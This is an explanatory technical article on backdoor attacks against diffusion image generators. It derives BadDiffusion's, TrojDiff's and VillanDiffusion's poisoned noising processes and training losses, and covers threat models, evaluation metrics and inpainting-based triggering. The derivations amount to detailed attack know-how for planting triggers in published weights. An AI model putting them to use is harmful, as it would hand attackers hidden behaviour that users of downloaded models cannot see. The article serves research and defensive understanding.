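# Backdoor attacks on latent diffusion and score-based generative models

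## Diffusion models, their families and what a backdoor is

A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to remove noise from data. To generate a sample, such as an image or a sound, it starts from pure random noise and removes a little at a time. A backdoor attack changes the model's weights so that it generates normally unless its input contains a secret pattern, called the trigger, in which case it produces an output the attacker chose in advance. The first such attacks, BadDiffusion and TrojDiff (both published in 2023), targeted the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), which works directly on pixels. *VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) extended the method to score-based models and to latent diffusion models, which include Stable Diffusion. How well an attack carries over from one kind of model to another depends on how similar they are.

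### Training and sampling

Training starts from a clean example x_0, such as an image, and a random step number t between 1 and T. The training program draws Gaussian noise ε with variance 1 and mixes it with the example:

x_t = α̂(t)x_0 + β̂(t)ε

The noise schedule consists of α̂(t), which sets how much signal remains at step t, and β̂(t), which sets how much noise is present. The image is almost intact at small t and almost entirely noise at t = T. The network ε_θ takes x_t and t and predicts ε. Its loss is the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², averaged over examples, steps and draws of noise. Because the formula gives any x_t directly from x_0, training can pick steps at random without computing the ones in between.

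Ho, Jain and Abbeel showed in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) that this simple loss yields high-quality images. They scaled pixel values to between −1 and 1 and used 1,000 steps. Each step shrinks the image slightly and adds fresh noise of variance v_t, which rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. Multiplying the shrinkage factors up to step t gives α̂(t) = √[(1 − v_1)(1 − v_2)…(1 − v_t)], and β̂(t) = √(1 − α̂(t)²). At the last step α̂ is about 0.006, so less than one per cent of the image's original amplitude remains.

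Generation runs the other way. The program draws x_T as pure noise, asks the network for the noise it detects, subtracts a fraction of that estimate, rescales, and adds a small amount of new noise:

x_{t−1} = [x_t − (v_t/β̂(t)) ε_θ(x_t, t)] / √(1 − v_t) + σ_t z

Here z is the new noise and σ_t is its size. After 1,000 such steps, the result is an image. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the process as gradually refining coarse structure into fine detail.

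The noise prediction also has a geometrical meaning. The score of a distribution is the gradient of its log-density, which points towards more probable data. For a known x_0, the noisy x_t follows a Gaussian with mean α̂(t)x_0 and variance β̂(t)². The gradient of its log-density is −(x_t − α̂(t)x_0)/β̂(t)², which equals −ε/β̂(t). The network does not know which x_0 produced its input, and the squared error drives it towards the average of ε over all the images that could have done so. That average is a rescaled score:

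ε_θ(x_t, t) ≈ −β̂(t) ∇ log q(x_t)

where q(x_t) is the density of the noisy data at step t. The minus sign is there because noise leads away from probable images and the score leads back to them. Learning the score through noise in this way goes by the name of denoising score matching. The older, direct method needs the trace of the network's matrix of derivatives, and *GenSBI* (2026) notes that this computation scales poorly to data with many dimensions, such as images.

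### Three families in one notation

Score-based models use the same idea but were derived differently. *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (2019) introduced the noise conditional score network (NCSN), a single network that estimates the score at many noise levels. Its noising process adds noise without scaling down the pixel values, so α̂(t) stays at 1 while β̂(t) grows from a tiny value to one so large that the image is negligible by comparison. The network outputs the score rather than ε, but the formula above converts one into the other. The original sampler goes from the largest noise level to the smallest. At each level it runs Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly takes a small step along the score and adds a little randomness.

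Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, put the DDPM and the NCSN into one framework. They showed that both training losses are weighted sums of denoising score matching terms. They called the DDPM's noising process "variance preserving" because the total variance stays at one if the data start with unit variance, and the NCSN's "variance exploding" because the variance grows without limit. Song and colleagues call both kinds score-based models, but Chou and colleagues reserve the term for the NCSN and its descendants. The narrower usage is more convenient for comparing attacks.

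A latent diffusion model (LDM) works on compressed codes of images, whereas a DDPM works on pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) proposed the design because diffusion models in pixel space use much of their capacity on details that nobody can see. An autoencoder is a pair of networks: an encoder that compresses each image into a smaller array of numbers, called a code, and a decoder that restores the image. The diffusion model learns to generate codes, and the decoder turns each generated code into an image in a single pass. The noise schedule is of the DDPM type. *MedIL* (2025), a paper on medical images, gives the LDM's noising process as the same sequence of shrinking and adding noise, ending in a Gaussian of variance 1. In the shared notation, x_0 now stands for a code, and the rest is unchanged.

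| | DDPM | NCSN | LDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What x_0 is | Pixels | Pixels | Autoencoder code |
| Signal α̂(t) | Falls from about 1 to about 0 | Stays at 1 | Falls from about 1 to about 0 |
| Noise β̂(t) | Rises from about 0 to about 1 | Rises from about 0 to a very large value | Rises from about 0 to about 1 |
| Start of sampling | Noise of variance 1 | Noise of variance β̂(T)² | Noise of variance 1, in code space |
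| End of sampling | Image | Image | Code, which the decoder turns into an image |

The autoencoder's reconstruction quality also sets an upper bound on the quality of the generated images, as *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper on Stable Diffusion 3, points out. The same limit applies to an attacker who trains the model on the latent code of a chosen picture, because the decoder adds its errors to the output however reliably the backdoor fires.

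Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion also take a text prompt as input. A text encoder converts the prompt into a list of vectors, which the denoising network uses at every step. An attacker can therefore hide a trigger in the prompt as well as in the noise.

### SDE and ODE samplers

The sampler is the procedure that runs the trained network backwards from noise, and one network can serve many samplers. Song and colleagues treat the noising process as continuous in time and describe it by a stochastic differential equation (SDE), dx = f(x, t)dt + g(t)dw. The term f is the systematic drift, which shrinks the image in a DDPM and is zero in an NCSN. The term g(t)dw is the random part. Run in reverse, the process obeys

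dx = [f(x, t) − g(t)² ∇ log q(x_t)]dt + g(t)dw̄

where w̄ is again random noise. An ordinary differential equation (ODE), with no random part, produces the same distribution of x_t at every moment:

dx = [f(x, t) − ½ g(t)² ∇ log q(x_t)]dt

An SDE sampler follows the upper equation and adds fresh noise at each step. Ho and colleagues' ancestral sampling is an SDE sampler. An ODE sampler follows the lower equation, so the starting noise alone determines the image. ODE samplers are popular because they are fast. Song and colleagues used one to cut the number of network evaluations by more than 90% without a visible loss of quality. DPM-Solver and UniPC are ODE samplers, and so is DDIM in its usual setting, though a parameter can make it random.

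The two equations agree exactly only if the score is exact and the steps are infinitely small. In practice, the choice of sampler affects image quality. Song and colleagues ran one NCSN-type model for 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), on which lower is better, was 4.79 with an SDE sampler and 15.41 with an ODE sampler. For a DDPM the gap was much smaller, 3.21 against 3.59. The equations also agree only if the network returns the score, which a backdoored network doesn't do when the trigger is present. Changing the sampler can then disable the attack. Chou and colleagues found that BadDiffusion works with SDE samplers and fails with ODE samplers.

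### Triggers, targets and poisoned data

An image trigger is a visible pattern such as a stop sign, a grey box or a pair of eyeglasses. The attacker stamps it onto a picture and centres the starting noise on that picture instead of on zero. The conditions for this method differ between model families. In a DDPM, the pattern and the noise are similar in magnitude. In an NCSN, the noise is far larger than any pixel value, and in an LDM, the starting point is a latent rather than an image. A text trigger is a word, a phrase or a symbol in the prompt.

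The target is the output the attacker wants. A backdoored classifier can only give a wrong label, but a generator gives the attacker more choice. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of nine attacks and four defences, distinguishes five kinds of target: a fixed image, a patch pasted into an otherwise normal image, an added object, a replaced object (a cat where the prompt asks for a dog) and a changed style. Nearly all the work on DDPMs, NCSNs and unconditional LDMs uses a fixed image.

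The poison rate is the share of training examples that carry the backdoor loss. Chou and colleagues give each example two switches, one for the ordinary loss and one for the backdoor loss, so an example can carry both. Poison rates are hard to compare between attacks. Every example in Chou and colleagues' text-trigger attack on Stable Diffusion carries both losses, so Lin and colleagues list its rate as 100%, compared with 10% for the image-trigger attacks.

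Data poisoning in general can make a model worse at everything, for instance by teaching it wrong pairings of captions and images, whereas a successful backdoor changes the model's outputs only when its trigger is present. BadDiffusion and its successors change the training loss as well as the data. Chou and colleagues argue that traditional data poisoning does not work on diffusion models because these learn the score of a distribution rather than the distribution itself. BiBadDiff, a later attack, changes only the data, by mislabelling part of the training set. When Lin and colleagues tested it on realistic prompts, the backdoor activated in 34% of cases, and the FID for ordinary prompts was 105, against 21 for a rival attack that also pastes a patch into the image. These results resemble general damage at least as much as a backdoor.

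### The usual threat model

Training a large diffusion model is expensive, so most users start from weights that others have published. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, write that manipulated models are easy to spread through open platforms such as Hugging Face. In the threat model of Chou and colleagues, the attacker controls training completely and publishes the weights. The user, who has some of the clean training data, downloads the weights, measures the quality of normal outputs, and accepts the model if the quality is as good as a clean model's. The attacker therefore has two goals, which Chou and colleagues call high utility (normal quality without the trigger) and high specificity (the exact target with it).

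This threat model covers how the weights reach the user but does not specify who supplies the triggered input. Anyone who types a prompt can include a text trigger. An image trigger in the starting noise is harder to deliver, because the software normally draws that noise itself and will practically never produce a stop sign by chance. Someone must be able to set the noise or the image that goes into the process. Chou and colleagues mention inpainting, where a user submits a damaged picture for repair, and a benign use in which a model's owner treats the trigger as a watermark and checks for the expected response. In TrojDiff, the attacker must also modify the sampler.

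### How researchers measure a backdoor

FID measures the quality of normal outputs. An image-recognition network extracts features from many generated and real images, and FID is the distance between the two sets of features, computed from their means and covariances. It cannot reveal a backdoor because nobody computes it on triggered inputs. In one of Chou and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, with a stop sign as the trigger and a picture of a hat as the target, a 20% poison rate made the backdoor work almost perfectly under the UniPC sampler. FID also improved, from 11.15 to 8.97, so a user who relied on it would have preferred the backdoored model.

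FID values also depend on the set-up. Ho and colleagues report 3.17 for their model against the training images and 5.24 against the test images. Chou and colleagues' results for a DDPM with no poisoned data include FIDs of 11.15 with UniPC, 12.14 with PNDM and 16.39 with DDIM. Their figures for the ancestral sampler come from BadDiffusion, and there the unpoisoned baseline ranges from 11.16 to 14.83 depending on the target, even though a model without a backdoor has no target. Differences of two or three points between separate experiments therefore mean little. LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, allows a stricter check. Researchers give the clean and the backdoored model the same prompt and noise and compare the two images, but a user who has only the downloaded model cannot do this.

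The mean squared error (MSE) to the target compares triggered outputs with the attacker's image pixel by pixel, and a value near zero means that the backdoor fired. The value that indicates failure depends on the target image. Without a backdoor, Chou and colleagues measured an MSE of 0.106 for the Corner target, 0.148 for both Shift and NoShift, 0.241 for Hat and 0.338 for Shoe. An MSE of 0.1 is therefore considerable progress for Shoe but no success for Corner. Because the MSE is an average, it also doesn't show how failures are distributed. At a 5% poison rate, the Hat attack reached 0.025 under UniPC, about a tenth of its baseline. This could mean that one output in ten missed the target entirely or that every output was somewhat off.

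Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and local structure, and equals 1 for identical images. It is more sensitive than MSE to faint noise over flat areas, and the two can rank results differently. At a 10% poison rate under UniPC, the Corner attack had a lower MSE than the Hat attack (0.009 against 0.012) but also a lower SSIM (0.75 against 0.92). Both measures need a fixed target image, so neither can score an attack that changes a style or swaps an object.

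The attack success rate is the share of triggered outputs that count as hits, so it depends on how hits are judged. Chou and colleagues count an output as a hit if its MSE falls below a chosen threshold, so a looser threshold gives a higher rate. Lin and colleagues use an image classifier and, separately, the multimodal model GPT-4o. For EvilEdit, an attack that makes Stable Diffusion draw cats in place of dogs, the classifier gave a rate of 37% and GPT-4o gave 61%. The rate also doesn't measure whether the rest of the picture matches the prompt. A version of the RickRolling attack, which tampers with the text encoder, scored 97% on the same task according to GPT-4o, but only 5.5% of the other details in the prompts were preserved. A high rate also proves little unless the target does not appear when the trigger is absent, which requires a separate count on clean inputs.

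### Three meanings of transfer

Researchers who write that a backdoor attack "generalises" or "transfers" can mean different things. They may mean that the attack method works on another family of models, so an attacker who can poison a DDPM can also poison an NCSN by training it afresh with a suitable loss. They may mean that an implanted backdoor still works after a change of sampler, so weights poisoned for one sampler produce the target when the user picks another. Or they may mean that a backdoor can pass from one model to another, for example when somebody trains a new model on the outputs of a poisoned one. The risk to users differs because an attacker must apply the method to each model separately, whereas a backdoor that passes between models could spread without further effort.

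The early results across model families concern the recipe for implanting a backdoor. Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a public DDPM on CIFAR-10 and a public LDM on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, to implant a backdoor in each. For the score-based case, they trained their own NCSN on CIFAR-10 and then poisoned it. They backdoored each model separately and did not transfer a backdoor from one to another. They also tested poisoned DDPMs with a range of ODE samplers, so their evidence on whether a backdoor survives a change of sampler is limited to that group.

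The separate training runs also make the families hard to compare. The LDM worked on larger images than the CIFAR-10 models, and the length of training varied. Chou and colleagues repeated most experiments three times, but ran those on the LDM, the NCSN and the CelebA-HQ version of the DDPM only once because they lacked computing resources. An attack may do worse on one family because of the noise schedule or the autoencoder, or because of the dataset, the training time or chance.

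## How a backdoor is trained into a pixel-space model

An attacker can backdoor an image classifier by stamping a trigger on some of the training images and changing their labels. Training then links the trigger directly to the wrong label. Diffusion training has no such labels, and no training example connects a particular starting noise with a particular finished picture. *TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) gives this as one reason why backdoor methods for older image generators are hard to apply to diffusion models.

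BadDiffusion and TrojDiff both train the backdoor by adding a second noising process. The ordinary process turns training images into pure noise, while the second turns the attacker's target into noise that contains the trigger. The network learns to reverse both. Because the two attacks mix in the trigger differently, only BadDiffusion works with the user's existing sampler.

### The poisoned process in BadDiffusion

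Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, designed BadDiffusion for the DDPM. The attacker chooses a trigger g and a target image y, takes a clean training image x, and stamps the trigger onto it:

r = M ⊙ g + (1 − M) ⊙ x

The mask M is 1 for the pixels that the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The result r is an ordinary photograph with, for example, a stop sign over part of it. The attacker then adds noise to the target while gradually replacing it with r:

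x′_t = α̂(t)y + (1 − α̂(t))r + β̂(t)ε

In the notation of the BadDiffusion paper, α̂(t) is √ᾱ_t, so the mean of the noisy image is √ᾱ_t·y + (1 − √ᾱ_t)·r. The amount of noise is the same as in clean training. At small t, the noisy image is almost entirely the target. When α̂(t) is 0.5, it is an even mix of the target and the stamped photograph, plus noise with standard deviation 0.87. At the last step, the target is almost gone and the noise is centred on r instead of zero. The weight on r, 1 − α̂(t), is BadDiffusion's version of the correction term ρ̂(t).

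Subtracting r from both sides shows why this works:

x′_t − r = α̂(t)(y − r) + β̂(t)ε

This is the ordinary DDPM noising process applied to y − r, with every image shifted by r. The ordinary sampling step is therefore correct for the shifted images, and shifting back gives the step that leads from triggered noise to the target:

x′_{t−1} = [x′_t − (1 − √(1 − v_t))r − (v_t/β̂(t))ε] / √(1 − v_t) + σ_t z

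The only new term is a small multiple of r, which someone has to subtract at every step. The user's software will not do this, because it runs the standard sampler. The attacker therefore trains the network to include the missing term in its noise prediction. For a clean example the loss is the usual ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖². For a poisoned example it is

‖ε + λ_t r − ε_θ(x′_t, t)‖², with λ_t = β̂(t)(1 − √(1 − v_t))/v_t

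Since v_t is never more than 0.02, λ_t is very close to β̂(t)/2. On a triggered input, the network thus learns to output the noise plus a fraction of the stamped photograph, at most about half. The standard sampler subtracts all of this as if it were noise, and the target remains. (At one point the main text of the paper gives r the weight √(1 − ᾱ_t) in x′_t. This is a misprint: the derivation in the appendix uses 1 − √ᾱ_t, and the loss follows from that.)

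Training hardly changes. Each example is either clean or poisoned, and each update applies the loss for that type of example. The clean examples preserve normal generation.

To set off the backdoor, the attacker centres the starting noise on the trigger alone, without a photograph. This exact input never appeared in training, but the photographs varied from example to example while the trigger stayed the same, so the trigger is the only reliable cue. It is also easy to detect under the noise, even if it shifts the values only slightly in the same direction. A trigger of 14 by 14 pixels in three colours covers 588 values, and the average of 588 independent noise values has a standard deviation of only 0.04.

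### How well BadDiffusion works

Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a public DDPM, which Google had trained on CIFAR-10, for 50 epochs (passes through the training set). They combined two triggers, a grey box and a stop sign, with five targets. The Hat and Shoe targets are pictures of objects, and the Corner target is a plain box. The NoShift target is the trigger pattern in its original position, and the Shift target is the same pattern moved up and to the left.

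At a 20% poison rate, the MSE to the target was below 0.001 for all ten pairs. At 10% it was between 0.0026 and 0.0095. At 5% it was still about 30 to 70% of the clean model's value, so the paper's conclusion that 5% is sufficient in most settings is generous. Results at this rate are also unstable. The MSE for the grey box and the Hat target is 0.158 in one set of results and 0.074 in another. Longer training helps. A model trained from scratch for 400 epochs at a 5% rate reached an MSE of 0.000003 for the same pair, but its normal images were worse, with an FID of 18.0 against 8.5 for the fine-tuned model.

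Fine-tuning a backdoor into a model takes few epochs, though perhaps not quite as few as Chou and colleagues suggest. They write that ten epochs are enough for the Hat target at a 20% poison rate, but the MSE was still 0.084 then, about a third of the clean model's value. After 20 epochs it was 0.007, which is much closer to a working backdoor.

The attack also worked on larger images. On CelebA-HQ, at 256 by 256 pixels, with eyeglasses as the trigger and a cat as the target, a 20% poison rate reduced the MSE from 0.385 to 0.003. The grey box trigger with the Hat target was harder to implant. Its MSE was still 0.066 at a 20% poison rate but fell to 0.001 at 30%.

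FID improved in most of these experiments, but the improvement can't be credited to the poison alone because the backdoored models had received extra training and the clean model had not. Chou and colleagues also fine-tuned the clean model on clean CIFAR-10 images and state that its FID improved as well. However, the figure they print is 28.59, which is worse than the original model's 14.83 and is probably another misprint, so the effect of the poison on its own remains unclear. The backdoor fails with ODE samplers, and clipping intermediate images to the normal pixel range often disables it.

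### TrojDiff and its modified sampler

BadDiffusion places a trigger on top of noise at full strength, which pushes some values outside their usual range. Chen and colleagues avoid this by reducing the noise to make room for the trigger. Their starting point is

x_T = (1 − γ)δ + γε

where δ is the trigger image and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the blend. In the main experiments δ is a picture of Hello Kitty and γ is 0.6, so the input is 40% trigger and 60% noise. Writing μ for (1 − γ)δ, the poisoned noising process is

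x_t = α̂(t)x_0 + β̂(t)(μ + γε)

Here x_0 is an example of the target. The trigger grows with β̂(t), as the noise does, whereas in BadDiffusion it grows with 1 − α̂(t).

The choice of γ is a compromise. At 0.9, triggered noise looks much like clean noise, and the network sometimes fails to tell them apart. At 0.3, there is too little randomness, and traces of the trigger remain in the finished images. For a second type of trigger, a white square in the bottom right corner, Chen and colleagues kept 10% noise inside the square because a perfectly white one left a grey patch in the output.

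The loss is the ordinary one, with no trigger term. The network therefore predicts only the noise, and the sampler has to remove the trigger. An ordinary sampler estimates the clean image as [x_t − β̂(t)ε_θ]/α̂(t). TrojDiff's sampler uses

[x_t − β̂(t)γε_θ − β̂(t)μ]/α̂(t)

It also adds a further multiple of μ at each step and scales the fresh noise by γ. All of these changes require the attacker's values of μ and γ. A standard sampler would treat the trigger as part of the picture, and the derivation gives no reason to expect that sampler to reach the target.

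This narrows the threat. In the scenario Chen and colleagues describe, the user receives only the weights and generates images normally, while the attacker activates the backdoor with the special sampler. The attacker must either run the model personally or change the code that runs it. In return, the attacker can write a matching sampler for each case, and TrojDiff works with DDIM even when DDIM adds no fresh noise.

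TrojDiff also allows more varied targets than a fixed picture. The attacker can choose a class already in the training data, such as horses in CIFAR-10 or smiling faces with heavy make-up and slightly open mouths in CelebA. The target can also be a class from outside the data, for which Chen and colleagues used handwritten eights, or a single image, for which they used Mickey Mouse. The table shows the results for the DDPM, and each range covers the two triggers. Success for a class is the share of outputs that a classifier assigns to it.

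| Target | CIFAR-10 result | CIFAR-10 FID (clean: 4.60) | CelebA result | CelebA FID (clean: 5.88) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class in the data | 79.3–90.1% success | 4.70–4.74 | 92.4–96.9% success | 5.44–5.86 |
| Class outside the data | 99.3–99.8% success | 4.78–4.81 | 99.2–99.7% success | 5.43–5.67 |
| Single image | MSE 0.00001–0.00002 | 4.59–4.63 | MSE 0.00001–0.00027 | 5.62–5.98 |

The classifier recognises only 90.0% of real test photographs of horses, so 90.1% is about the highest score to expect on this measure. A clean model trained on CIFAR-10 would produce a horse roughly one time in ten. With DDIM, the success rate was slightly lower for CIFAR-10 horses, at 81.5 to 87.3%, and stayed above 97% for the handwritten eights.

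The FID comparison is fairer than BadDiffusion's because the clean baseline had the same amount of fine-tuning. Clean fine-tuning alone raised FID on CIFAR-10 from 3.18 to 4.60. Averaged over the two triggers, the backdoor raised it by at most 0.20 for the DDPM and 0.57 for DDIM. This is good evidence that a backdoor doesn't have to damage normal images.

TrojDiff seems to need more training, however. When Chen and colleagues used horses as the target and DDIM as the sampler, the attack's success rate was still 0% after 20,000 training steps and reached 85.9% after 50,000. BadDiffusion's 50 epochs are about 20,000 steps. Part of the difference may come from the target, since a whole class is harder to learn than one picture.

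### The CIFAR-10 baseline

In VillanDiffusion, Chou and colleagues repeated the pixel-space experiments with a loss suited to ODE samplers, fine-tuning the same public DDPM for 100 epochs. Their results are the natural baseline for the attacks on other model families. The table gives their results with the UniPC sampler for two trigger-target pairs.

| Poison rate | Stop sign to Hat: MSE | Stop sign to Hat: FID | Grey box to NoShift: MSE | Grey box to NoShift: FID |
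|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.241 | 11.15 | 0.121 | 11.15 |
| 5% | 0.0250 | 8.94 | 0.0258 | 9.30 |
| 10% | 0.0123 | 8.95 | 0.0056 | 9.60 |
| 20% | 0.000125 | 8.97 | 0.000167 | 10.20 |
| 50% | 0.000073 | 9.51 | 0.000062 | 13.17 |
| 90% | 0.000089 | 12.08 | 0.000198 | 30.87 |

For the stop sign and the hat, the MSE at a 10% poison rate is about a twentieth of the clean model's, so the backdoor usually works but sometimes fails. At 20%, the MSE is about a two-thousandth of the clean model's. FID remains better than the clean model's up to a poison rate of 70%, so the attacker can choose from a wide range of rates.

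Results for the grey box are different at high poisoning rates. FID matches the clean model's at 30% but rises to 30.87 at 90%, and a user who checked image quality would notice the change. With BadDiffusion and the ancestral sampler, the same pair reached 52.92. Poisoning more than 20% of the data gains the attacker nothing, because the MSE is already close to zero at that rate.

The damage to image quality depends on the trigger and the target, as well as on the shortage of clean training images. At a 90% poison rate, only a tenth of the training images are clean whichever trigger the attacker uses, yet BadDiffusion's FID with the stop sign stayed between 7.2 and 8.0 for all five targets. Chou and colleagues suggest that training collapses more easily with a simple trigger. Quality suffered most when both the trigger and the target were plain shapes. With the grey box at 90%, FID was 55.4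 for the plain Corner target but 12.3 for the shoe.

### Access to the starting noise

Nearly all of these measurements come from experiments in which the researchers added the trigger to the starting noise. A real attacker can rarely do this, because the user's software samples that noise. An attacker who controls the sampler hardly needs a backdoor, since they could replace the finished image instead.

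Inpainting can also activate the backdoor, because the damaged picture that a user submits may already contain the trigger. Chou and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 using a BadDiffusion model with a stop sign as the trigger, Corner as the target and a 10% poison rate. They damaged 2,048 images by adding noise, removing lines or cutting out a box. The model repaired images that had no stop sign and produced the target when the sign was present. In VillanDiffusion, Chou and colleagues repeated the test on 1,024 images with the Hat and Shoe targets, a 20% poison rate and four ODE samplers, and again report that both normal repair and the backdoor worked.

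These experiments resolve the technical half of the objection by showing that the backdoor can work when the attacker controls neither the random noise nor the sampling code. They do not show how the trigger gets into somebody else's picture. Attackers who submit their own pictures only see the target on their own screens, which matters little unless other people see the result or another system acts on it. To reach other users, an attacker would have to circulate marked pictures and wait for someone to repair one with the backdoored model.

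A naturally occurring trigger would remove this difficulty. Chou and colleagues chose eyeglasses for the face model because they are a realistic feature of a portrait. But their experiments stamped one particular drawing of glasses onto the image, and real glasses differ in shape and position, so the results do not show that a photograph of someone wearing glasses would set off the backdoor.

The fixed target also limits what an attacker could achieve through inpainting. A user who asks for a repaired portrait and receives a cat will notice immediately. The cat stands in for an offensive image, which could shock or embarrass people, but the attack could not alter a picture without the user noticing. Chou and colleagues mention more serious possibilities in object detection, image segmentation and reinforcement learning, where diffusion models help to make decisions and inputs may come from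 a camera. An attacker would then only need to place a trigger in front of the camera, but Chou and colleagues did not test such an attack.

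## One training loss for different noise schedules and samplers

BadDiffusion's formulas rest on two assumptions that hold for a DDPM with its original sampler but not in general. The first is that the signal fades, which raises the weight on the stamped photograph, 1 − α̂(t). In an NCSN, α̂(t) stays at 1, so the weight stays at 0 and the trigger never enters the poisoned data. The second is that the sampler adds fresh noise at each step. An ODE sampler adds none, and it needs the network to add about twice as much of the photograph to its noise prediction as BadDiffusion's formula specifies.

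VillanDiffusion replaces both assumptions with adjustable parameters. A separate function ρ̂(t), the correction term, controls how much of the trigger is present at step t. The parameter ζ, which is 1 for SDE samplers and 0 for ODE samplers, adjusts the network's training target.

### The poisoned process

The general form of the poisoned noising process is

x′_t = α̂(t)y + ρ̂(t)r + β̂(t)ε

As before, y is the target, r is a clean image with the trigger stamped on it, and ε is Gaussian noise. The attacker can choose ρ̂ but must leave α̂ and β̂ unchanged, because the user's sampler relies on the model's original noise schedule.

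The trigger's coefficient must be 0 at t = 0, because the process starts from the target with no trace of the trigger. It must be 1 at t = T, so that the noise is centred on the trigger at full strength, as it will be when someone activates the backdoor. Between these points the attacker can choose any smooth curve.

BadDiffusion's choice, ρ̂(t) = 1 − α̂(t), meets both conditions in a DDPM, apart from the 0.6% of the signal that remains at the last step. Setting ρ̂(t) = β̂(t) instead would keep the trigger in a fixed proportion to the noise. The poisoned image would then be α̂(t)y + β̂(t)(r + ε), with the trigger as part of the noise. TrojDiff's process also has this form, except that it weakens the noise to offset the added trigger.

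### From the process to single steps

The formula above gives any x′_t directly from the target, but a sampler moves from one step to the next. The derivation therefore needs the transition between neighbouring steps:

x′_t = k_t x′_{t−1} + h_t r + w_t z

Here z is new noise of variance 1. The three coefficients follow from the requirement that the transition must reproduce the formula at every step:

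k_t = α̂(t)/α̂(t−1)

h_t = ρ̂(t) − k_t ρ̂(t−1)

w_t² = β̂(t)² − k_t² β̂(t−1)²

The first coefficient, k_t, shrinks the target by the right factor. It also shrinks the trigger and the noise already in the image, so h_t adds the missing trigger and w_t adds the missing noise. Suppose α̂ falls from 0.61 to 0.60 in a DDPM with BadDiffusion's choice of ρ̂. The weight on r has to rise from 0.39 to 0.40. Multiplying by k_t = 0.9836 reduces the old 0.39 to 0.3836, so h_t is 0.0164. The same reasoning, applied to the noise variance, gives w_t² = 0.0325.

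The method is general because a program can compute these numbers from a list of the values of α̂, β̂ and ρ̂, even when the schedule has no convenient formula. Chou and colleagues worked out the transition for BadDiffusion by hand. It multiplies x′_{t−1} by √(1 − v_t), adds (1 − √(1 − v_t))r, and adds noise of variance v_t. The general formulas give the same coefficients and variance. For an NCSN, k_t is 1, so h_t is the increase in ρ̂ and w_t² is the increase in β̂². For an LDM, the coefficients follow the DDPM pattern, and y and r are codes.

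Bayes' rule then reverses the transition. For a known target and a known r, the average of x′_{t−1} given x′_t is

[x′_t − h_t r − (w_t²/β̂(t))ε] / k_t

Without the term in r, this is the ordinary denoising step. VillanDiffusion writes the average as F(t)x′_t + H(t)r − G²(t)ε. Matching coefficients gives F = 1/k_t, H = −h_t/k_t and G² = w_t²/(k_t β̂(t)). H is negative whenever h_t is positive, because the reverse step has to remove some of the trigger.

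### The loss

The user's sampler has no term for r. When its steps are small, one step has the form

x_{t−1} = F(t)x_t − ½(1 + ζ)G²(t)ε_θ(x_t, t) + fresh noise

With ζ = 1, the sampler subtracts the full G² times the network's output and then adds fresh noise. With ζ = 0, it subtracts half as much and adds none. In either case, the only way for the attacker to supply the missing H(t)r is through ε_θ, the one part of the formula that the published weights control. The output must therefore be

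ε − [2H(t)/((1 + ζ)G²(t))] r

The full training loss combines this with the ordinary one:

s_c ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² + s_p ‖ε − [2H(t)/((1 + ζ)G²(t))] r − ε_θ(x′_t, t)‖²

The switches s_c and s_p turn the two losses on or off for each training example. Since H is negative, the minus sign in front of the bracket gives a positive multiple of r. The attacker can compute the coefficient once for each step and store it, so a poisoned update takes about as much computation as a clean one.

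BadDiffusion is the special case in which ρ̂(t) = 1 − α̂(t) and ζ = 1. The coefficient of r is then −H/G² = h_t β̂(t)/w_t². Substituting BadDiffusion's transition gives β̂(t)(1 − √(1 − v_t))/v_t, which is the λ_t in BadDiffusion's loss.

### Why the two kinds of sampler differ by a factor of two

An SDE sampler subtracts the predicted noise at twice the rate of an ODE sampler and compensates by adding fresh noise, so the two procedures balance out for ordinary noise. But the fresh noise contains none of the trigger, so whatever part of r the network outputs, an SDE sampler removes twice as much of it per step as an ODE sampler does. To remove the trigger at the same rate under both samplers, the network has to output half as much of it for the SDE sampler.

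The factor can be checked without the transitions or Bayes' rule. For a fixed target, photograph and draw of noise, x′_t follows a smooth path, and its rate of change is α̂′y + ρ̂′r + β̂′ε, where primes on the schedule functions are time derivatives. Rearranging the formula for x′_t gives y = (x′_t − ρ̂r − β̂ε)/α̂. Substituting this for y turns the rate of change into

(α̂′/α̂)x′_t + (ρ̂′ − ρ̂α̂′/α̂)r + (β̂′ − β̂α̂′/α̂)ε

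An ODE sampler moves the image at the rate (α̂′/α̂)x′_t + (β̂′ − β̂α̂′/α̂)ε_θ. The two rates agree if the network's output is

ε + [(ρ̂′ − ρ̂α̂′/α̂)/(β̂′ − β̂α̂′/α̂)] r

In training, r and ε vary, and many combinations could have produced the same x′_t. The squared error drives the network towards the average output over these combinations. An ODE sampler needs this same average to reproduce the distribution of x′_t at each time t, so the argument holds even though r differs between samples.

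For a DDPM, α̂² + β̂² = 1, so β̂′ = −α̂α̂′/β̂. With ρ̂ = 1 − α̂, the numerator in the square brackets simplifies to −α̂′/α̂ and the denominator to −α̂′/(α̂β̂), so their ratio is β̂. The network must therefore output ε + β̂r for an ODE sampler, but BadDiffusion trains it to output ε plus about half of β̂r.

At α̂ = 0.6 and β̂ = 0.8, the poisoned image is 0.6y + 0.4r + 0.8ε. An ODE sampler needs 0.8r in the network output at this point, and BadDiffusion gives about 0.4r. Suppose the sampler takes a small step back to α̂ = 0.61, where the weight on r should be 0.390. The table shows the resulting weight for each combination of sampler and network output.

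| Sampler | Output contains 0.4r | Output contains 0.8r |
|---|---|---|
| SDE | 0.390 | 0.374 |
| ODE | 0.398 | 0.390 |

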